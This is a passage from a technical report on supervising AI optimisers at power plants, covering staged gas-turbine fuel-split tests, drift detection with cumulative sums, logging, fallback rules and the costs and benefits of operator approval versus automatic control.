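| Reading | At 12% | Predicted at 11% | Restore 12% if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 14 ppm | 13 ppm | Above 14 ppm at the end of the hold |
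| Carbon monoxide | 5 ppm | 6 ppm | Above 9 ppm |
| Pulsation in the worst combustor, average | 1.0 psi | 1.2 psi | Above 1.5 psi |
| Pulsation in any combustor, highest peak | 1.3 psi | 1.5 psi | Above 2.2 psi at any moment |
| Spread of exhaust temperatures | 50°F | 50°F | Above 80°F |

The 1.5 psi limit allows for the model's usual error. If the errors in its pulsation predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 psi, a result above 1.5 psi is more than three standard deviations above the prediction, which would rarely happen by chance.

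The peak limit is slightly below the alarm. On one General Electric turbine, EPRI reports alarm settings from 2.4 to about 4 psi, depending on the frequency, and combustor damage from vibration at 4.5 to 6 psi. A Siemens/Westinghouse turbine has alarms as low as 0.5 psi at some frequencies. Each plant therefore has to use the limits for its own machine.

The table includes carbon monoxide because it often rises when nitrogen oxides fall. In one General Electric tuning test that EPRI reproduces, lowering the target exhaust temperature by 10°F reduced nitrogen oxides from 8.8 to 7.5 ppm but raised carbon monoxide from 6.6 to 16.8 ppm.

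The separate monitor that can cut the load or trip the turbine must also be working, since pulsations can grow faster than an operator can react. EPRI describes an Alstom system that reduces the load to zero within two minutes when the danger is moderate. It trips the turbine only when the danger is serious, because a trip itself stresses the machine.

### One percentage point, then a hold

The operator moves the pilot's share to 11 percent and leaves every other setting unchanged. Steps of this size are common. EPRI gives steps of 1 to 2 percent for adjusting the fuel to a combustor, with pulsation measured again after each step. A user in the Control.com thread *DLN Tuning gas turbines* describes testing fuel splits in 1 percent increments.

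The General Electric procedure allows a five-minute hold at each setting, but only after three hours at full load, so that the metal is already hot. It also requires the evaporative coolers to be off and rules out testing in rain, fog or snow. The operator of this turbine holds each setting for 15 minutes, letting it settle for the first five and measuring for the other ten.

A longer hold also makes the operator more likely to catch occasional bursts. Near the point where pulsations begin, a combustor like Bonciolini and colleagues' could stay quiet during a short test and become loud afterwards. Averaging can hide a brief burst, so the screen should also keep the highest peak. It should show the worst combustor separately, because one unstable combustor barely changes the average of 14.

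After 15 minutes, nitrogen oxides have fallen to 13.1 ppm, almost exactly as predicted. However, the average pulsation in combustor 6 has risen by 0.7 psi to 1.7 psi, instead of by the 0.2 psi the AI predicted. No alarm has sounded, and the highest peak, 2.0 psi, is within its limit. But the average is above 1.5 psi, so the operator restores 12 percent.

If the operator had continued to 10 percent and the pulsations had kept rising at the same rate, they would have reached 2.4 psi, the lowest alarm setting in EPRI's example. They could also have jumped much higher. The model's correct prediction of nitrogen oxides does not justify continuing, because its prediction of pulsations can still be wrong.

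The operator doesn't need to know the cause before undoing the change. Engineers can look for it afterwards, starting with the fuel nozzles in combustor 6. EPRI says that even a 1 percent change in fuel flow can make a very lean flame unstable. In one turbine it describes, fuel flow varied by 8.2 percent between burners, and cleaning reduced the variation to 3.2 percent.

Any second attempt should be a new recommendation, with a prediction that takes the first result into account. In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) built an optimiser that works this way and tested it on laboratory combustors. It starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if its model predicts, with a margin for uncertainty, that the result will stay within a limit. It updates the model after each test. The method can miss the best setting if reaching it would mean crossing an unsafe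 region, but that is an acceptable trade-off on a working turbine.

### Going back safely

Restoring 12 percent is safe here because the turbine was running well at that setting half an hour earlier, at the same load and in the same weather. An old setting becomes less reliable as conditions change. On one turbine in EPRI's report, a drop in outside air temperature from 22 to 6°C could make one type of pulsation about ten times stronger. If the operator had waited until a cold night to reverse the change, 12 percent might no longer have been enough.

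The operator also needs to know which other settings have changed. If the automatic controls adjusted the airflow after the fuel split changed, restoring only the split would create a combination that nobody has tested. The log should record all the related settings before the first step, and the operator should be able to restore them from the ordinary controls, even if the AI has failed.

The operator then holds again and confirms that the readings return to their earlier values. In this case, pulsations fall to 1.0 psi and nitrogen oxides rise to 14 ppm. If restoring the setting had left pulsations at 1.5 psi, the operator would have needed to reduce load and call an engineer.

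Bonciolini and colleagues' combustor switched between quiet and loud at different settings depending on the direction of the change, so a turbine may need more than its original pilot share to become quiet again. When they changed the mixture faster, the pulsations started later and were stronger at onset. The researchers warn that too fast a change may irreversibly damage the machine before the setting returns to its safe value.

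Restoring the previous fuel split can't repair a cracked liner, remove pollution already released, or relight a flame after a trip. When the plant assigns a tier to a change, it treats the change as irreversible if it risks any of these outcomes.

A fast change is sometimes better than small, slow steps. EPRI describes an Alstom turbine that pulsated strongly for about a second while switching from its pilot flame to its main flame during startup. The usual remedy was to make the switch faster, before the pulsations could build up. If the turbine has to cross a known unstable region, engineers should plan the crossing and never let the operator pause in the middle.

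### Confirming a small efficiency gain

A fall in nitrogen oxides from 14 to 13 ppm is about 7 percent, which good instruments can detect within minutes. Fuel savings are often much smaller. Suppose another recommendation is expected to lower the heat rate by 0.5 percent, and each heat-rate reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percent. One reading before the change and one after would give almost no evidence of whether the heat rate had fallen.

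Averaging more readings reduces the error. With n independent readings before the change and n after, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

standard error = 1% × √(2 ÷ n)

With 32 readings on each side, this is 0.25 percent, so a difference of 0.5 percent is two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a result as real. The number of readings needed on each side rises quickly as the gain gets smaller:

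| True gain | Readings if each has 1% error | Readings if each has 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 32 | 8 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 50 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. If the true gain is exactly 0.5 percent, the measured difference after 32 readings on each side will be below the threshold about half the time. The plant needs about 65 readings on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain.

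The readings must also be independent. Thirty-two readings taken a minute apart share the same weather, fuel and instrument errors, so they contain much less information than 32 readings from different days.

Conditions can easily change the heat rate by more than the gain. In the General Electric test mentioned earlier, the air entering the compressor warmed from 28 to 46°F during a 20-minute run, and output fell from 88.0 to 83.6 megawatts. The heat rate rose by nearly 3 percent, about six times the gain in this example, although the fuel split hadn't changed.

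Engineers correct for such differences using curves that relate performance to air temperature, pressure, humidity and other conditions. CleanAir Engineering's *Overview of Gas Turbine Performance Testing* (2018) explains the method in the 2014 edition of ASME's test code. The code requires one 30-minute run, but CleanAir recommends three. In its example, an error between 2 and 3°F in air temperature would change the corrected heat rate by 0.5 percent. BSI's *Gas turbine combined cycle power plants thermal performance tests* covers comparisons of performance before and after a modification at plants that combine gas and steam turbines.

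In CleanAir's example, the uncertainty in the turbine's output is 1.12 percent with instruments that just meet the code and 0.55 percent with better ones. Nearly all of this is constant error, and using the same instruments before and after a change cancels much of it. The random part is about 0.1 percent, so the 1 percent assumed here would be too pessimistic for a carefully controlled test. But in daily operation, changes in weather, fuel and equipment add more variation. A plant can find its own figure by repeating the measurement on ten ordinary days without changing anything.

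Gradual wear can hide a gain or create a false one. Suppose dirt building up in the compressor raises the heat rate by 0.5 percent a month. If the plant takes one reading a day for 32 days at the old setting and then 32 days at the new one, the two sets of readings are about a month apart on average, so the dirt would hide a 0.5 percent improvement. Alternating between the settings every day or two avoids this because wear then affects both sets almost equally.

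Vendors' examples need the same scrutiny. Grobbe (2023), in *The automated DLE optimizer for LM2500(+) & LM6000*, a presentation on an automatic tuning product, reports that one turbine's efficiency rose from 32.58 to 33.21 percent, or about 1.9 percent less fuel for the same output. The example compares one measurement before with one after. If each had a random error of 1 percent, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. The minimum fuel saving promised for the product, 0.5 percent, would be much harder to confirm.

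A plant that receives many small recommendations can test their combined effect instead. Suppose it turns the AI off for one randomly chosen shift in twenty, as it might already do to maintain manual skills. In a year of 12-hour shifts, it would have about 36 readings without the AI and 694 with it, enough to detect an overall gain of about 0.34 percent. This would show whether the AI was saving fuel, but not which recommendations worked.

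If a gain is too small to confirm, operators should record that in the log. They can still keep a harmless change that is probably useful, but they shouldn't shorten the life of the boiler or turbine for a saving they can't measure.

### Using past predictions to detect drift

The log also shows whether the AI's predictions are getting worse. The 0.5 psi error in combustor 6 was obvious, but a model can also drift so gradually that no single result looks wrong. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detects this drift by adding up small errors in the same direction.

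After each comparison, the software subtracts the predicted value from the observed one and divides the result by the usual standard deviation of these differences. This gives y. It then updates the sum, S, which starts at zero:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + y − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps ordinary scatter from building up in S, and the software raises an alarm when S goes above 5. A second sum does the same for errors in the other direction. ISO's *Control charts* (2021) gives formal procedures for this method.

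Suppose engineers compare predicted and observed pulsations once a day, at a steady load, and the usual standard deviation is 0.1 psi:

| Day | Observed minus predicted (psi) | y | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
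| 9 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

No single difference reaches two standard deviations, but the sum raises an alarm on day 9. S has been above zero since day 3, so to find the cause, engineers should check what changed around then, such as a new fuel supply or a replaced sensor. Since day 3, the pulsations have averaged about 0.13 psi more than predicted.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the cumulative sum with an alarm that responds only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, the cumulative sum takes about 10 readings to detect it, compared with 44 for the single-reading alarm. The cumulative sum also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings on average instead of one every 370. The single-reading alarm detects large shifts slightly faster, so a plant should use both.

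These figures assume that the errors are independent and average zero when the model is working properly. Hourly errors may not be independent, because an unusual afternoon affects several readings in a row. Errors from accepted recommendations may not average zero, because an optimiser tends to choose settings whose benefits it has overestimated. The daily comparison at unchanged settings avoids much of this problem, and it continues even when operators reject every AI recommendation.

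The plant needs a separate cumulative sum of prediction errors for each quantity the AI predicts. EPRI describes a combustor liner in which a crack grew for a week. Pulsations rose from 1.5 to 3 psi, still below the 4 psi alarm, and the exhaust temperature fell from 618 to 610°C, but nitrogen oxides didn't change. When the crack opened, pulsations jumped to 10 psi, nitrogen oxides rose ninefold, and the turbine tripped. A cumulative sum of the pulsation errors could have given several days' warning, while one for nitrogen oxides would have given none.

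This is also a reason not to let the software correct its predictions automatically. Adding 0.13 psi to every pulsation prediction would make the AI look accurate again, but if the cause were a growing crack, the correction would hide it. A person should find out whether the model, the sensor or the turbine has changed before anyone adjusts the model.

### What each log entry must hold

The software should save the prediction before the change and prevent anyone from editing it afterwards. The entry for the fuel split would look like this:

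| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Number 2,417, 9:10 a.m., AI model version 3.2; cut pilot share from 12% to 10%; expires 10:10 a.m. |
| Predictions | At 11%: nitrogen oxides 13 ppm, average pulsation 1.2 psi. At 10%: 12 ppm and 1.4 psi |
| Checks | Passed data tests, limits and simulation, with the readings used |
| Decision | Accepted at 9:32 a.m., with the operator's name and reason |
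| Stopping conditions | The full table, saved before the first step |
| Operating conditions | Load, air temperature, pressure and humidity, fuel composition, and related settings |
| Action | 11% at 9:40 a.m., with the setting requested and the valve positions measured |
| Result | Nitrogen oxides 13.1 ppm; pulsation in combustor 6 averaged 1.7 psi, with a peak of 2.0 |
| Outcome | Restored 12% at 9:55 a.m.; readings back to normal by 10:10 |
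| Follow-up | Inspect the fuel nozzles in combustor 6, with a named engineer and a due date |

Each entry should include the model version, because a retrained model needs a new cumulative sum. Emissions entries should also include the oxygen level, since extra air dilutes the exhaust and lowers the pollution reading. Rejected and expired recommendations need entries too, with the result and outcome left blank. Leaving them out would make the AI look better than it is, because the log would omit the proposals that operators recognised as bad.

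### When to return to control without the AI

For the fuel split, the rule for returning to control without the AI could be:

**Stop using the AI's recommendations and return to the tested fuel schedule if one prediction is wrong by more than three standard deviations, if any cumulative sum goes above 5, or if the pulsation monitor or emissions analyser fails.**

The fuel schedule is a fixed table of fuel splits for each load, and the ordinary controls can follow it without the AI. The error in combustor 6 was five standard deviations, so under this rule the AI's advice on the fuel split stops that morning. Its advice on other settings can continue if its predictions for them are still accurate and don't depend on the same faulty reading or model.

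The rule will sometimes stop an AI that is working properly. With one comparison a day and four predicted quantities, the cumulative sums alone would give a false alarm about every four months. This is acceptable if the plant runs well without the AI and an engineer can review the alarm within a day or two.

Returning to the schedule is also a change to the turbine. If the AI has gradually moved the pilot's share to 10 percent and the schedule calls for 12, the operator should go back one point at a time, holding after each step, unless the turbine is in danger. Engineers should also retest the schedule every season and after replacing combustor parts, because otherwise the schedule may no longer be safe when the plant needs it.

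The AI's advice can resume once an engineer has found the cause, corrected it and checked the predictions against new data. The cumulative sum should then restart at 2.5 instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start lets the chart detect a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 6 readings instead of about 10, so the plant finds out sooner if the repair didn't work.

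## Operator approval compared with automatic control

The fuel-split trial took an hour from recommendation to recovery and ended with the turbine in the same state as before. Commercial software already adjusts the same kind of setting every two seconds without operator approval. Requiring approval therefore needs a justification. Its benefit depends mostly on how serious a mistake would be and how often the AI makes one.

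### The case for approval

Operator approval works best when the plant changes slowly enough for a person to keep up. In October 2020 the American power company Vistra began using a heat-rate optimiser at Martin Lake, a coal-fired plant in Texas. McKinsey's *An AI power play* describes how its consultants and Vistra's staff trained a neural network on two years of plant data. Every 30 minutes the software recommended settings that would improve the heat rate, and operators decided whether to use them. McKinsey reports that after three months the plant's efficiency had risen by more than 2 percent, saving $4.5 million a year.

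That is about $257 for every half-hour of the year, so Vistra could easily afford to have someone read the advice. Vistra extended the optimiser to another 67 generating units, where efficiency improved by an average of 1 percent and savings came to more than $23 million. If that is a yearly figure, each unit saved only about $20 per half-hour, and the cost of five minutes of an operator's time becomes significant by comparison.

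McKinsey helped to build the optimiser, so its figures are not independent. They also cover only three months, and changes in weather over a year can move the heat rate by more than 2 percent. The 1 percent average across many units is probably a better guide to what another plant should expect. Vistra still uses AI routinely. Its *Sustainability Report 2025* lists machine learning and heat-rate monitoring among the services of the centre that supports its plants, but the list does not include any savings.

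Advisory mode also produces information that automatic mode doesn't. Vistra tested an earlier model on duct burners, which burn extra fuel to boost a plant's output when demand is high. While the developers were still building the model, operators reviewed its recommendations and discussed which ones made sense and which other variables to test. The finished analysis showed that the plant could use the burners about 30 percent less. As long as a model stays in advisory mode, operators can improve it in this way by rejecting recommendations and explaining why.

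The savings depend on operators accepting the advice. A Vistra manager told McKinsey that people had to learn to trust the model, and that they used it more once they saw its recommendations made sense.

### The case for automatic control

Gas turbine combustion changes too quickly for an operator to approve each adjustment. A specialist usually tunes the flame temperatures and fuel splits each season, which GE Digital (2022) says may take a few days. The settings suit the weather and fuel on those days but become less suitable as conditions change. GE Digital, now part of GE Vernova, launched Autonomous Tuning in January 2022 to replace most of this work.

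The software records how the turbine behaves across its operating range, builds a neural network model from the data, and then sends adjustments to the turbine's controller every two seconds. A person couldn't approve each of the resulting 43,200 adjustments a day, which is 900 times as many as an optimiser would suggest if it gave advice every half-hour.

The company has claimed the same fuel saving, 0.5 to 1 percent, since the launch. The better argument for automatic control is that it may prevent problems an operator would be too slow to stop. GE Vernova's *Gas Turbine Performance Software* describes a plant that had six episodes of strong combustion pulsations in the year before installation and none afterwards. If the rate had still been six a year, a year with none would happen by chance about one time in 400. The plant also went from four manual tunings to none and avoided 12 days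 of downtime.

Another customer could not control its fuel quality, and its turbine repeatedly tripped or lost its flame. According to GE Vernova's webinar *Reduce Acoustics, Emissions, and Fuel Spend with Automated Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Tuning*, the turbine had no blowouts and no trips from pulsations in the 12 months after automated tuning was installed. An approval step would have been little use there because the fuel could change again before anyone had read the proposal.

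GE Vernova chose these examples to sell a product, and other things may have changed at the plants. The webinar also presents a test in which engineers switched the software off and on to compare emissions under equal conditions, but the turbine's load differed between the two runs. The presenter explains that emissions had limited the plant's output until the software was switched on. Removing that limit may be a real benefit, but the difference in load means the two emissions readings don't isolate the effect of the tuning.

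The product covers fewer machines than GE Digital indicated at launch. In 2022, GE Digital said it worked with any manufacturer's gas turbine. As of 2026, GE Vernova sells it for low-emission aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, and names its own LM2500 and LM6000 models. A webinar viewer who asked about a Mitsubishi turbine was told that the turbine would need a separate product, for which no date was set.

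Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* describes a rival system that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to better results. Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, written by a Siemens Energy executive, says that the usual methods would have needed about 100 years of operating data, which made trial and error on a real turbine too slow. The company's engineers developed a way to learn from much less data. One part of the system adjusts the fuel distribution and exhaust temperature to reduce emissions and pulsations, and Siemens Energy reports about 10 percent lower nitrogen oxide emissions.

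The other part recovers power that a turbine has lost through wear. It calculates the turbine inlet temperature from an energy balance, then adjusts the controls to bring that temperature back to its target. If the calculation is 10°C too low, the controller will keep running the blades 10°C too hot while the operator's screen shows the temperature on target.

Siemens Energy first installed such a controller at the Jebel Ali power complex in Dubai. In early results, five turbines each produced up to 3.5 megawatts of extra power. In July 2026 the owner, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), reported a total gain of 28.9 megawatts from 14 turbines, or about 2.1 megawatts each, in *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026). It also reported yearly operating savings of AED 8.72 million, or roughly $170,000 per turbine. The announcement doesn't cover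 how often operators had to step in or whether the controller ever caused a trip.

Automatic tuning is no longer experimental. NS Energy's *Modernising 4000F and V94.3A Fleets for Renewables-Driven Flexibility* reports more than 50 installations of AutoTune, a system from the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia. The latest version of AutoTune uses machine learning to detect early signs of pulsations and act before they build up.

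Yet few plants have handed over more than individual jobs like this one to automatic control. ABB, which supplies industrial control systems, ranks plants from level zero, fully manual, to level five, where nobody needs to be present. In POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes*, published in May 2026, an ABB manager puts about 80 percent of the company's clients at level one or two and very few at four or five. The manager thinks a fully autonomous plant is at least five years away and that the obstacle is operators' trust, not the technology. Because ABB sells that technology, it has an interest in attributing the delay to trust.

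### How Google removed the approval step

Google moved from advice to automatic control in its data centres, which use large amounts of electricity to keep their servers cool. From 2016, an AI recommended changes to fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to make them. In August 2018, Google announced that the AI was making the changes itself at several sites.

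*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that data centre operators learned some better practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand.

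The new system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effect of possible actions, and chose the combination that would use least energy within the safety limits. Google gave it eight safeguards:

- The AI discarded any action it was not confident about.
- Software compared each action with limits that the operators had set, and the local control system then checked it against limits of its own.
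- The AI and the data centre stayed in constant communication.
- Monitoring software watched for breaches of the limits.
- After a breach, the system automatically went to a neutral state.
- Transfers between the AI and the ordinary controls were gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- The ordinary rules stayed ready as a backup.
- Operators could override the AI or switch it off at any time.

Google also limited the AI to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings at first to improve safety. The improvement over past performance grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later.

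Most of these safeguards would suit a power plant, but Google's results are harder to transfer. A server room warms up slowly enough for the backup to act, whereas pulsations can damage a combustor in seconds. Google's account also gives the energy savings but not how often the AI had to hand back control.

### Speed and savings

Automatic control is plainly faster, but the published figures don't show that it saves more fuel.

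| System | Who makes the change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra, Martin Lake | Operator | More than 2% more efficient |
| Vistra, 67 other units | Operator | 1% more efficient on average |
| GE Vernova Autonomous Tuning | AI, every 2 seconds | 0.5–1% less fuel |
| DEWA plant-wide controller, first phase | AI | 2.2% more efficient |
| Google cooling, from 2016 | Data centre staff | About 40% less cooling energy |
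| Google cooling, from 2018 | AI, every 5 minutes | 12% improvement, rising to about 30% |

The DEWA figure is for a second system at Jebel Ali, which controls a whole block of the plant. Dubai Media Office's *DEWA and Siemens Energy Launch Phase Two of AI Plant Intelligent Controller* (2025) reports the figure and an agreement to extend the system to two more blocks. The 40 percent figure for Google's advisory system comes from MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

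The table can't show whether operator approval or automatic control works better, because its rows describe different machines and measure improvement from different starting points. A coal boiler, for example, has more settings to improve than a well-tuned gas turbine. But the table is some evidence that requiring approval doesn't lose most of the benefit. A fair test would run one optimiser on one unit, alternating every few days between approval and automatic mode.

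The saving lost while waiting for an operator's approval depends on how often the best setting changes. If an operator takes ten minutes to act, the plant loses about 2 percent of the possible saving when the best setting changes every eight hours, and half when it changes every 20 minutes.

### Errors that people catch and errors they add

An operator can stop a bad change that has passed every automatic check, for example when a phone call from the grid's control centre gives them a reason to. It is uncertain how often operators would do this, though 24 of 42 people in the 2012 life-support experiment rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis.

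Operator approval can also introduce errors. An operator can type 1,050 instead of 1,005, accept a proposal after the load has changed, reject good advice, or be busy with something else. Whitfield (2026), in *Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls*, reports on software that advises drilling crews when to start and stop their generators. The data scientist behind the software said that crews sometimes leave every generator running, perhaps because they are distracted or dealing with another problem. In field trials, crews dismissed less of the advice from a newer, predictive version than from the older one based on fixed rules. Better advice can therefore recover some of the lost benefit while leaving the decision to the crew.

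Automatic control avoids these operator errors, but it repeats its own error until something stops it. A tuner with a faulty sensor can make 1,800 bad changes in an hour, each following from the last, whereas an operator who misreads one recommendation makes one bad change.

GE Vernova says its tuner can't harm the turbine because it acts only through the turbine's control system, whose safety limits still apply. But those limits don't prevent slow damage, such as the liner crack that EPRI described.

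Alhazmi's experiment, which had no human operators, can't settle which arrangement makes fewer harmful errors.

### Workload, accountability and tampering

Automatic control saves operators from reviewing recommendations, which can take four hours a day when there are 48 of them. In the webinar, GE Vernova's presenter explains that a specialist must still produce the original fuel schedule and update it after major hardware changes, although the same presenter says that customers can set the software and forget it. Someone also has to watch for drift and regularly test the fallback schedule.

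When an operator must approve each change, the log records who accepted it. This record is useful only if that person had the time and evidence to refuse. An operator who approves 48 changes a shift without being able to check them takes the blame for decisions that the AI is in effect making.

In automatic mode, responsibility moves to whoever set the limits, tested the model and allowed it to run. *No Boots on Deck?*, a March 2026 article in POWER by a Siemens Energy vice president, argues that operators must keep final authority and be able to trace and verify every decision. It treats fully autonomous operation as a long-term vision. Siemens Energy also sells a tuner that acts without operator approval, so "final authority" has to mean setting the limits and being able to switch the system off.

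The plant also needs to know who approved the model now in use, and GE Vernova's accounts differ. The webinar describes the software updating its models without human intervention. Saker's *The Benefit of AI/ML Solutions for Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Efficiency* describes a human-supervised step, after which the model must pass quality checks. A buyer should have the contract specify who approves model updates, because if the software replaces its own model unsupervised, last year's test results are for a different model from the one now running the turbine.

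Tampering is easier to contain in advisory mode if operators enter the values themselves. The AI then needs no connection that can change plant settings. The plant can send it data over a one-way link, and an attacker who takes over the AI still has to persuade an operator to enter a harmful value. An "accept" button weakens this protection because the AI's computer must be able to send commands to the control system, and an attacker might send one without anyone pressing the button.

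An automatic system always needs a connection to the plant's controls. GE Vernova runs its tuner on a server at the plant and links the server to the company for monitoring. Customers can unplug this link or use a system that records each session and allows access only at set times. Unplugging the link prevents access from outside the plant, but someone inside could still tamper with the server. The turbine's controller therefore needs limits that the server can't change.

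### When approval pays for itself

Consider a 400-megawatt gas unit with a heat rate of 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour. At full output it burns:

400,000 kW × 6,500 Btu per kWh = 2,600 million Btu an hour

A saving of 0.5 percent is 13 million Btu an hour. At $4 per million Btu, it is worth $52 an hour.

Four dollars is a reasonable gas price to plan with. In January the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast average prices of just under $3.50 for 2026 and just under $4.60 for 2027 (*We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly*, 2026). By November it expected cheaper gas, averaging $2.87 (*Short-Term Energy Outlook*, 2026). The saving is $37 an hour at $2.87 and $60 an hour at $4.60.

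A trip costs far more. If lost sales, restart fuel and wear on the machine total $200,000, the optimiser would need 3,846 hours at full output, or about 160 days, to recover that amount. Each plant should use its own figure for the cost of a trip.

Operator approval also costs money. Suppose a recommendation arrives every 30 minutes and takes an operator five minutes to review. At $90 an hour, each review takes $7.50 of the operator's time. If late decisions and wrong rejections also lose a fifth of the $26 that the optimiser would have saved in that half-hour, or $5.20, each approval costs $12.70 in total.

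Approval pays for itself when the harm it prevents is worth more than this. Assume that operators stop half of the harmful recommendations that have passed the automatic checks. The break-even error rate is:

$12.70 ÷ (0.5 × $200,000) = 0.0127%, or about 1 in 7,900

At 17,520 recommendations a year, this is about 2.2 trips a year. If the AI acting alone would cause more than that, approval saves money. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of the error:

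| Cost of one harmful error | Break-even error rate | At 17,520 recommendations a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (wasted fuel) | 1 in 39 | 445 a year |
| $200,000 (a trip) | 1 in 7,900 | 2.2 a year |
| $5 million (a wrecked turbine part) | 1 in 197,000 | One every 11 years |

The price of gas barely changes the threshold for a trip, which moves only to about 1 in 8,900 at $2.87. How carefully the operators check recommendations matters much more. If they stop only a tenth of the harmful ones, approval costs more than it saves until the AI's error rate reaches about 1 in 1,600.

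In the earlier example with two unrelated checks, 1 recommendation in 5,000 was wrong and passed both. If one in ten of those would trip the unit, the trip rate is 1 in 50,000 recommendations, and operator approval costs more than it saves. With the shared fault, the rate is about 1 in 8,500, which is close to break-even. Removing a shared fault can therefore help a plant as much as adding an approval step.

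The calculation so far leaves out harmful slips by operators. Suppose one approval in 20,000 leads to a mistake, such as a mistyped setpoint, that costs as much as the AI's errors. For a trip, the threshold rises from 1 in 7,900 to about 1 in 4,400. For $5 million of damage, it rises from 1 in 197,000 to about 1 in 9,500, and slips account for most of the new threshold. Where a mistake would be this expensive, the control system should compare the operator's entry with the value that passed the checks, and reject the entry if they differ.

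### What a year without errors proves

A plant needs to know how often its AI is wrong to use the break-even rate. A good track record is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it appears.

Suppose the AI makes 17,520 recommendations in a year and none of them causes harm. The true error rate, p, could still be above zero. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean year would happen only 5 percent of the time:

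(1 − p)^17,520 = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ 17,520 = 0.017%, or about 1 in 5,800

At the same volume, this is still three harmful errors a year. The break-even rate for errors that cause a trip was 2.2 a year, so one year without an error isn't enough to show that the plant would be better off without operator approval. Showing that would take about 16 months without an error, or about 34 years if each error cost $5 million.

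The bound of three a year doesn't depend on how many decisions the AI makes. A tuner that acts every two seconds makes nearly 16 million adjustments in a year. If none does harm, the upper bound on the chance of harm from each adjustment is about 1 in 5 million, which over 16 million adjustments is again three a year. A vendor who quotes millions of safe adjustments is therefore only reporting how long the system has run.

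A longer record helps. According to the GE Vernova webinar, one customer used the tuner for five years without having to stop it. If that meant five years with no harmful error, the upper bound on the rate of such errors would be 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. But software can cause wear without anyone having to stop it, and a company tends to talk about its best customer. A buyer needs the total number of harmful events across all installations, divided by the total years of operation.

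Combining records from many units is quicker than relying on one. Vistra's 68 units, each with a recommendation every 30 minutes, would produce the equivalent of 34 years of clean records from one unit in six months. This works only if the units run the same model on similar machines, but McKinsey says teams tailored the optimiser to each plant.

The calculation also assumes that each recommendation has the same chance of being wrong, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. In practice, errors cluster under particular conditions, so a record from a mild year with steady fuel is weak evidence about a heatwave, however many recommendations it includes. The record also applies only while the model and the turbine stay the same. Finally, somebody must be able to recognise the harm when recording the outcome. A recommendation that overheats boiler tubes would be wrongly counted as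 a success if the tubes took three years to crack.

A record from advisory mode has a more basic problem, because it shows how well the AI and the operators did together, not how the AI would have done alone. Suppose operators rejected 5 percent of the recommendations, or 876. If just 1 percent of those would have tripped the unit, the AI alone would have caused about nine trips in a year for which the log records none. Before removing the approval step, engineers should run the rejected recommendations through a simulation and count the harmful ones as errors.

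In advisory mode, each recommendation starts from settings that a person has accepted, whereas in automatic mode it starts from the AI's own previous changes. A series of small automatic changes could therefore move the plant into operating conditions it has never run in. Only a trial in automatic mode can test this, so the trial should begin where a mistake would do little harm.

### Automatic control within narrow limits

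Confining the AI to a small range, as in the automatic tier, often costs less than operators expect, because most of the gain comes from the first part of the move. Near the best setting, fuel use typically follows a curve that is steep at first and then flattens out. If the extra fuel is proportional to the square of the distance from the best setting, an AI that may go only halfway captures:

1 − (½)² = 75% of the saving

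If a boiler is running at 3.6 percent oxygen and the best setting is 3.0, lowering the oxygen to 3.3 could achieve three-quarters of the saving. Stopping there also leaves a larger margin against carbon monoxide if the AI's estimate of the best setting is wrong.

Google planned to widen its limits as the technology matured. A plant that does the same should widen them one step at a time. Before each step, operators should check that the AI's predictions were accurate near the current limit, because accuracy in the middle of the range is weak evidence of accuracy there.

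### A time window for veto

With a veto window, the screen shows a proposed change and a countdown. The change takes effect when the time runs out unless an operator objects. This lets operators concentrate on proposals that look odd, and good recommendations no longer expire when operators are too busy to approve them.

The weakness is that a proposed change goes ahead unless an operator objects. If operators properly examine a quarter of the proposals and stop half of the harmful ones among them, they stop only one harmful change in eight. They will probably miss the most when alarms are sounding, which is when a bad change could do the most damage.

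A veto therefore suits changes that plant staff would almost be willing to automate, such as a small move in boiler oxygen just outside the automatic range. It is a poor substitute for approval where a mistake could crack a rotor. The veto countdown should stop during alarms, load changes and shift handovers, and the proposal should expire if nobody has confirmed in the last few minutes that they are at the desk. The log should record "no objection" separately from "approved", so that nobody mistakes an unread proposal for a reviewed one.

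### One control loop at a time

A manager at the automation company Schneider Electric, quoted in POWER, recommends starting with advice that engineers and operators review, then moving to automatic control one loop at a time. If automatic control works on one loop, staff have a reason to trust it on the next.

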